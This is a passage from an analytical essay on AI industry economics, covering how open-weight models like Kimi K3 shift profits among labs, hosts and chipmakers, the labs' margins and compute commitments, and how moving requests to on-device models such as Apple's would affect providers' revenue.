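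On this reading, open-weight competition moves profits between companies in the supply chain instead of destroying them. Z.ai had the best open-weight model until K3 arrived, and it had little else to sell. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but their shares barely fell or even rose, because each has other large businesses, such as cloud computing, games or phones.

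The comparison can't prove this. Companies were reporting quarterly results in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also marking down semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga doesn't try to separate these effects and warns that they could have hidden part of the reaction or exaggerated it. Z.ai and MiniMax weren't listed when R1 came out, so nobody knows whether R1 would have hurt their share prices as much.

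Part of the pattern holds despite these doubts. In January 2025 NVIDIA's shares fell almost twice as far as the semiconductor index, which suggests that investors were reacting to something specific to AI chips. In July 2026 they fell less than the index, so general pessimism about chipmakers could explain the whole decline. Z.ai lost more than a third of its value in two days, which is much too large a fall for general pessimism to explain.

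The fears of 2025 did not come true, at least over the next year and a half. NVIDIA's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier.

Valuations of the US labs also rose after K3 before they fell. In July investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each. By early November, some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from an earlier expectation of about $2 trillion, according to 吕. OpenAI had reportedly lowered its target valuation for its next funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and the amount it hoped to raise from $30 billion to $20 billion. 吕 attributes the change to falling technology shares, more expensive finance for data centres and doubts about how long the spending will take to pay off.

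### The precedent of open-source software

Open-source and commercial software both make money today, although established software companies feared in the 1990s, as open source spread, that nobody would pay for a product with a good free substitute. Taboga gives several reasons why both have lasted, and each has some parallel in AI.

Open-source software suited organisations with their own engineers, which wanted to inspect the code, change it or run it on their own machines. Other customers wanted a finished product with support, even when a free version existed. AI customers are split the same way today, between companies like DoorDash, whose engineers test dozens of open-weight models, and offices that buy Claude accounts.

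Software companies also began selling things that a free download didn't include, such as managed databases, security and consulting. Some made money from the free software itself. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, began supporting it on its Azure cloud, and Amazon built cloud services around open-source programs that others had written. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are similar attempts to benefit from open release.

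Free software also enlarged the whole market. Free web servers made it cheap to start an internet business, and those businesses then bought databases and computing power.

The losers were companies whose main product became free. Sun Microsystems, which sold expensive servers with its own version of the Unix operating system, lost much of its market to cheap machines running Linux, and Oracle bought it in 2010.

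OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Sun in some ways. Microsoft and Oracle could give up revenue on one program because they had many others. Google can do the same with models because it has a search engine and a cloud. Anthropic has Claude Code and other applications, but about 83% of its 2025 revenue came from charging by use, according to Huxiu. It also rents much of its computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If profits move from models to infrastructure, these three companies are better placed to collect them, though they would lose some of the gain because they own shares in the labs.

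Other differences favour the labs. Every answer from an open-weight model takes expensive chip time, so the model, unlike Linux, is never free to use. Improvements also depend on a few companies that pay for expensive training runs, and Taboga stresses that these companies publish their models for strategic reasons. If those reasons change, the free supply could stop.

### Whether demand grows fast enough

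Providers rely mainly on rising use to offset falling prices. If OpenAI cuts a price by 80%, it needs five times the volume to keep the same revenue, and more than that to keep the same profit. If a million output tokens of GPT-5.6 Luna cost OpenAI $0.60 to produce, the cut from $6 to $1.20 reduced its profit on them from $5.40 to $0.60, so it would have to sell nine times as many to earn the same profit.

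He and colleagues found that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, nearly 68 times as much in fifteen months. Much of the growth comes from agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. Taboga calls this growth the Jevons paradox, after the observation that using a resource more efficiently often increases its total use. The closed models of the big US labs lost most of their share of OpenRouter's traffic, but their volume there still grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026.

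Higher demand for AI doesn't necessarily benefit the companies that develop models. NVIDIA earns money whichever model runs on its chips, and companies that host open-weight models are growing quickly. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a US host, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. This comparison overstates Fireworks' relative volume, because OpenAI's surely grew over those five months.

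Spending is a better measure than tokens, and the US labs are still well ahead on spending. Liu writes that in August eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly thirty categories of work.

### The case that selling models becomes a low-margin business

Revenue growth doesn't settle whether selling models will be profitable. ChinaTechNews' *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a republished Vox article, argues that investors expected too much because they compared AI labs with companies like Facebook and Airbnb. Those companies could add users at almost no cost and keep their position without constantly rebuilding the product, because people go where other people already are. An AI lab pays for every answer and has to train ever more expensive models to keep its position.

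Investors accepted these costs partly because they expected them to keep competitors out, since few start-ups could raise enough money to match Claude or GPT. The Vox article argues that the Chinese labs have weakened this protection by coming close to the frontier with much less money. If several companies can sell nearly the same product, competition pushes the price towards the cost of answering, and customers keep most of the benefit. Cloutier and colleagues call this outcome disastrous for the labs' margins, although their own projection is less gloomy.

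SemiAnalysis had made the opposite case in July. It expected Anthropic to invest its high margins in new models that would extend its lead over both closed and open-weight competitors, and considered a value of $6 trillion the most likely outcome if the company kept executing well. The two sides mainly disagree about whether customers will keep paying extra for the newest abilities. SemiAnalysis bases its case on Anthropic's success in selling agents to businesses, while the pessimists expect each new ability to become cheap within months.

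Anthropic's results partly support both sides. Its adjusted margin of 15% is respectable but far below the margins of the big internet companies, and it excludes real costs such as share-based pay. Part of the shortfall should be temporary, because Anthropic expects its long-term contracts to replace the expensive capacity it now rents at short notice.

Those contracts also make low margins harder to sustain. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, and about $448 billion by the end of 2030, according to 吕. About $214 billion of the total is subject to unmet conditions or can be cancelled, so Anthropic could avoid part of it.

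Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew about 23% in the three months from July to October. If that pace continued, Anthropic would take in roughly $112 billion over those twelve months, and the $70 billion in commitments would be about 62% of revenue. That is a little above the 58% it spent on computing in the third quarter, when it made a loss. If it had to charge 20% less for the same use, revenue would fall to about $90 billion and the commitments would be 78% of it.

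## What a move to on-device models would do to providers

A model that runs on the customer's own phone or computer earns no provider a fee per token. If many requests moved to such models, providers would still lose a much smaller share of their revenue than of their requests, because long, difficult jobs use most of the tokens. A provider that relies on easy work or can't find another use for its chips could go out of business.

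Today, Kimi and DeepSeek mostly move spending from one service to another, because a company that leaves Claude for a hosted copy of Kimi still pays the host. If the company moved to a model on its own devices instead, it would stop paying Anthropic without starting to pay a host or the owner of a data centre. The American companies known to have adopted Chinese models run them on servers, so the claim that on-device models will take providers' revenue is still a forecast.

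### Requests, tokens and revenue

Suppose a provider receives 100 requests. Seventy are easy and use 1,000 tokens each, and thirty are hard and use 20,000 each. If every easy request moves to the customers' devices, the provider loses 70% of its requests but only

70,000 ÷ 670,000 ≈ 10%

of its tokens. The average request in this example uses 6,700 tokens, which is realistic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an opinion piece by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, cites an average on OpenRouter of about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Requests from coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input.

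The effect on revenue depends on prices. If a fraction s of requests are easy, and a hard request brings in r times as much as an easy one, the provider loses this share of its revenue when the easy ones leave:

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × r)

r can vary widely. One step in a long agent job might reread 17,000 stored tokens, read 2,500 new ones and write 500. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, that step costs 4.8 cents. An easy request with 900 tokens of input and 100 of output costs 1.1 cents on Fable and about an eightieth of that on Claude Haiku 5.5.

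| Easy requests | What customers pay | Revenue from a hard request, relative to an easy one | Revenue lost if all easy requests leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | Fable prices for hard requests, Haiku prices for easy ones | About 350 times | Under 1% |
| 70 of 100 | The same price for every token | 20 times | 10% |
| 70 of 100 | Fable prices for everything, with the discount on stored text | 4.3 times | 35% |
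| 95 of 100 | The same price for every token | 20 times | 49% |
| 95 of 100 | Fable prices for everything, with the discount on stored text | 4.3 times | 81% |

Devices could also handle some of the hard requests. If every token costs the same and half of the thirty hard requests move to devices along with the seventy easy ones, the provider loses 55% of its revenue.

A provider loses the least revenue to on-device models when its customers already send easy work to its cheap models. A company that uses Fable for everything could save nearly as much by switching its easy requests to Haiku as by moving them to laptops, and it would have no new software to maintain. By cutting the prices of their small models, OpenAI and Anthropic have already given up much of the revenue they could lose to on-device models.

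The more a provider owes in fixed payments, the less revenue it can afford to lose. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months to September 2027 would take up about 62% of its revenue if its recent growth continued. Losing about 38% of that revenue would leave just enough to meet the commitments and nothing for salaries, though Anthropic could cancel some of the commitments.

If 70% of requests are easy, a provider that loses all of them loses at least 35% of its revenue only if a hard request brings in less than about four times as much as an easy one. If hard requests bring in more than that, a loss of this size requires easy requests to make up a larger share of the total, or devices to handle some of the hard requests too. The provider must also be unable to sell the freed capacity to other customers. Even then, growth could make up for the loss. If Anthropic lost 35% of its revenue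 at once and the rest kept growing by 23% a quarter, its revenue would recover in about six months.

### Free users, subscribers and usage data

Some of the users who might leave cost the provider money. A free user who sends ten easy requests a day uses 3.65 million tokens a year. At nine input tokens for each output token, that usage would cost 51 cents at GPT-6 Luna's list prices and about $10 at GPT-6.2 Sol's. If 100 million such people moved to models on their phones, the provider would save at most $51 million a year if it had been serving them Luna, and at most $1 billion if it had been serving them Sol, a mid-range model.

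Subscriptions work the other way, because everyone on a plan pays the same. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. Sixty of them ask only easy questions and cost the provider $1 each, while the other forty run long jobs and cost $25 each.

| | Subscribers | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $2,000 | $1,060 | $940 |
| After the sixty light users cancel | 40 | $800 | $1,000 | −$200 |

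Light users account for 6% of the cost and 60% of the revenue, so losing them turns a profit into a loss. If they keep their subscriptions and only move their easy questions to a laptop, the provider's profit rises slightly. The danger therefore comes from light users who cancel because a local model is good enough for everything they do.

Providers can protect themselves by charging heavy users more. Emberson and Sevilla note that OpenAI added a $200 ChatGPT plan alongside its $20 one, and that Anthropic reduced usage limits at peak hours. They mention reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, as much as a $20 subscriber pays in fifteen months. Anthropic is less exposed to cancelled subscriptions than OpenAI, because it earned most of its 2025 revenue by charging for use. OpenAI has the largest base of consumer subscribers, according to Taboga.

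Providers also lose data when work moves to devices. Taboga points out that a provider collects its customers' conversations, corrections and signs of satisfaction as a by-product of serving them, and that rivals can't buy this data. Free users supply it too, so when they leave, a provider saves money but learns less about what people want. The loss would matter less for agents, because the long jobs from which a lab learns most about agents are the ones most likely to stay on its servers. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem, since a copy of Qwen on a laptop sends nothing back to Alibaba.

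### Gains and losses by party

| Party | If work moves to a hosted open model | If work moves to the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | Lose the fee and the data | Lose the fee and the data, but no longer pay to serve free users who leave |
| Third-party hosts | Gain the fee | Lose any of that work they had |
| Cloud companies | Still rent out the chips | Lose the rent |
| Makers of data-centre chips | Little change | Sell fewer chips for that work |
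| Device makers | Little change | May sell more devices, or more expensive ones |
| Developers of open-weight models | Earn something from their own API or a licence | Usually earn nothing |

Hosts are in the weakest position with small models, because a customer with a good laptop can download the model for free and run it there instead. They are much safer with large models such as Kimi K3, which is too big to run on a phone. A move to local models would therefore push hosts towards the biggest open-weight models, and some hosts now have to share revenue from those with the developer.

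Cloud companies would lose business in proportion to the chip time used by the requests that moved to devices, and easy requests use little. Emberson and Sevilla estimated how much text the world's NVIDIA Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could have written 20 billion tokens a second, but with 128,000 tokens of input, they could have written only 500 million. Writing the same amount of text therefore takes forty times as much chip time with the longer input.

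Developers that earn nothing from local copies need another source of income. Alibaba has its cloud, and Google charges for Gemini while also publishing the Gemma models, some of which run on phones. Xiaomi makes phones as well as the open-weight MiMo models, so it can recover the cost of its models through phone sales. Its shares rose 3.9% when Kimi K3 came out, though its other businesses could explain the rise as easily as its phones. A developer with no devices or cloud can still sell its model to a company that has them.

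### How Apple divides the work

Google has made such a deal with Apple. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, according to their joint statement, published by Google (2026). Apple presented the result on 8 June, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). Apple describes five models, which run in three places:

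| Model | Where it runs | Size | Work it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | The device | 3 billion parameters | Text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | 20 billion parameters, 1 to 4 billion active | Includes dictation and spoken voices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | – | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | – | Making and editing images |
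| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | – | Agent tasks and complex reasoning |

Apple's 20-billion-parameter model would take up 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter, more than the memory of an iPhone 16 Pro. Apple stores it in flash, where a phone keeps photos and apps, and loads only the parts in use into memory. An ordinary mixture of experts can't work this way, because it picks new experts for every token and flash is too slow to supply them. Apple's model picks a set of experts for the whole prompt and changes them only occasionally while it writes. This lets a phone run a model larger than its memory, but the model still uses at most 4 billion parameters at a time.

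Apple's own tests suggest that its server models are improving faster than its on-device ones. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core to the previous on-device model on 45.6% of prompts and preferred the older model on 23.3%. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud to its predecessor on 64.7% of prompts and preferred the predecessor on 8.7%. Each model was compared only with its predecessor, so these numbers don't directly measure the gap in quality between the on-device and server models.

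Apple pays Google for a custom Gemini model, but the companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. State of AI, an annual review of the industry, puts the price at roughly $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. If that figure is right, Google earns about 40 cents a year for each of Apple's 2.5 billion active devices, though many of those are too old to run the models. About 4.2 million people paying $20 a month would bring in as much, and Anthropic took in $1 billion every five or six days in the third quarter.

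Google may earn more from Apple than the fee, because Apple trained its models on Google's TPU chips and now relies on Google's cloud for its hardest requests. But Google gets no Apple user data from the deal, AppleInsider reports, so it gives up the data that makes serving customers valuable. Apple says it doesn't train on its users' interactions either. Some features do send data to Google's servers, and Apple notifies users when they do (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features*).

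The arrangement gives Apple a reason to move work onto phones. If Apple doesn't charge for each request, every answer from a server costs it money, while an answer from the phone uses the customer's battery. A provider that sells tokens has the opposite incentive.

Apple told investors in January 2026 that most people with an iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence were using it (MacRumors, 2026). That is a large number of people, but the figure predates the new models. It also counts users rather than requests, so someone who lets the phone summarise notifications counts as much as someone who has stopped using ChatGPT.

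### What Mac sales show

Strong sales of Apple's computers look like better evidence that AI is moving out of the data centre. Apple sold more Macs in its 2026 financial year than in any previous year, despite shortages of several models (MacRumors, *Apple Announces a New Mac Sales Record*, 2026). In August it released new versions of the Mac mini and Mac Studio earlier than usual because businesses were buying so many for AI, according to a report by The Information described in MacRumors' *Apple Caught Off Guard by AI Demand* (2026). Doug Brooks, who manages Apple's chip products, said people were choosing the two desktops to run agents (MacRumors, *Apple Silicon Exec Explains Mac Mini AI Demand and On-Device Future*, 2026).

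An agent needs a computer to open files and run programs, even when its model runs on a server. *Blame AI companies for Mac mini and Mac Studio shortage* (Pandey, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were buying these Macs for agent work, and they are unlikely to be using them to replace their own models. People who buy a Mac for an agent may therefore buy more tokens. AppleInsider's *Why AI is driving demand for Mac mini and Mac Studio* (2026) disputes that AI explains the shortage at all, though it accepts that AI gives businesses reasons to buy Macs.

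Memory limits how far device makers can benefit. In July Apple expected shortages of iPhones, Macs and iPads to get worse that quarter, and rising memory costs were squeezing its margins, according to iClarified's *Apple Details Supply Constraints, Memory Costs, and Siri AI Plans* (2026).

### Shared servers and idle devices

Servers also use expensive memory, but they keep it in use for more of the day. Someone who asks a desktop Mac thirty questions a day, at 3.5 seconds each, uses its AI for 105 seconds a day. If the same machine ran around the clock, it could serve about 800 such people.

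Sharing a chip also saves energy. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a data-centre chip handling 64 requests at once gave about 27 times as many correct answers per joule as a Mac handling one. Both ran the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures cover only the processors, not the data centre's cooling. For the Mac's owner, the electricity costs less than a tenth of a cent per question, which few people would notice.

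Phone users are more likely to notice, because generating text drains the battery. Ehsani and colleagues cite research in which devices usually used less energy to fetch an answer from a server than to generate it locally.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a mixed system handling 80.2 million questions in one day. Four small models on Macs answered the questions they could, and a large open-weight model on a data-centre chip answered the rest. The mixed system cost 74% less than sending every question to the large model if it always chose the right model, and 59% less if it chose correctly 80% of the time.

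Most of that saving came from the smaller models rather than the Macs, as the researchers acknowledge. A provider could make the same saving by running the small models on its own servers. The simulated data centre also handled only 16 requests at a time, which made it look less efficient than it could have been. Two of the researchers work at Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, and hosts would still answer the hard questions in such a system.

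### Whether demand outgrows the chips

Losing easy work need not hurt providers if they have buyers for the capacity it frees. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing about 3.4-fold. At those rates, devices would have to handle 66% of all tokens after one year, and 88% after two, to keep demand on servers from growing faster than supply.

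Much of that demand comes from agents, which do longer jobs as models improve. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as engineers at Meta or Apple, they alone would need between 10 trillion and 350 trillion tokens a day. Each improvement in the best models also lets people give AI new kinds of work, which start out on servers because small models can't yet do them.

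These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the article as its authors' opinion rather than the institute's. The tenfold figure comes mainly from counts of tokens at Google and across all providers, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from large models. Google accounts for about a quarter of the total, and a good part of that is probably the summaries above its search results. Small models may write many of these summaries, but a phone could not produce them alone because it has no index of the web.

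More recent evidence still points to a shortage. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and in its November overview, listed in *Our latest work*, it described demand for AI chips as still greater than supply. Anthropic's $5 billion bill for capacity at short notice also fits a shortage. Prices fit less well. Emberson and Sevilla expected a shortage to make the largest models more expensive, but the best closed models cost about a fifth less in November than in the summer.

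Deloitte forecast that running models, as opposed to training them, would take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025. It expected most of that work to stay in data centres and on companies' own servers, and thought it unlikely to shift to consumer devices that year. Emberson and Sevilla expect everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models, and the largest models to be used for work such as coding, where customers will pay for them. The small models could run on phones, but providers can also run them on their own servers and keep the customer.
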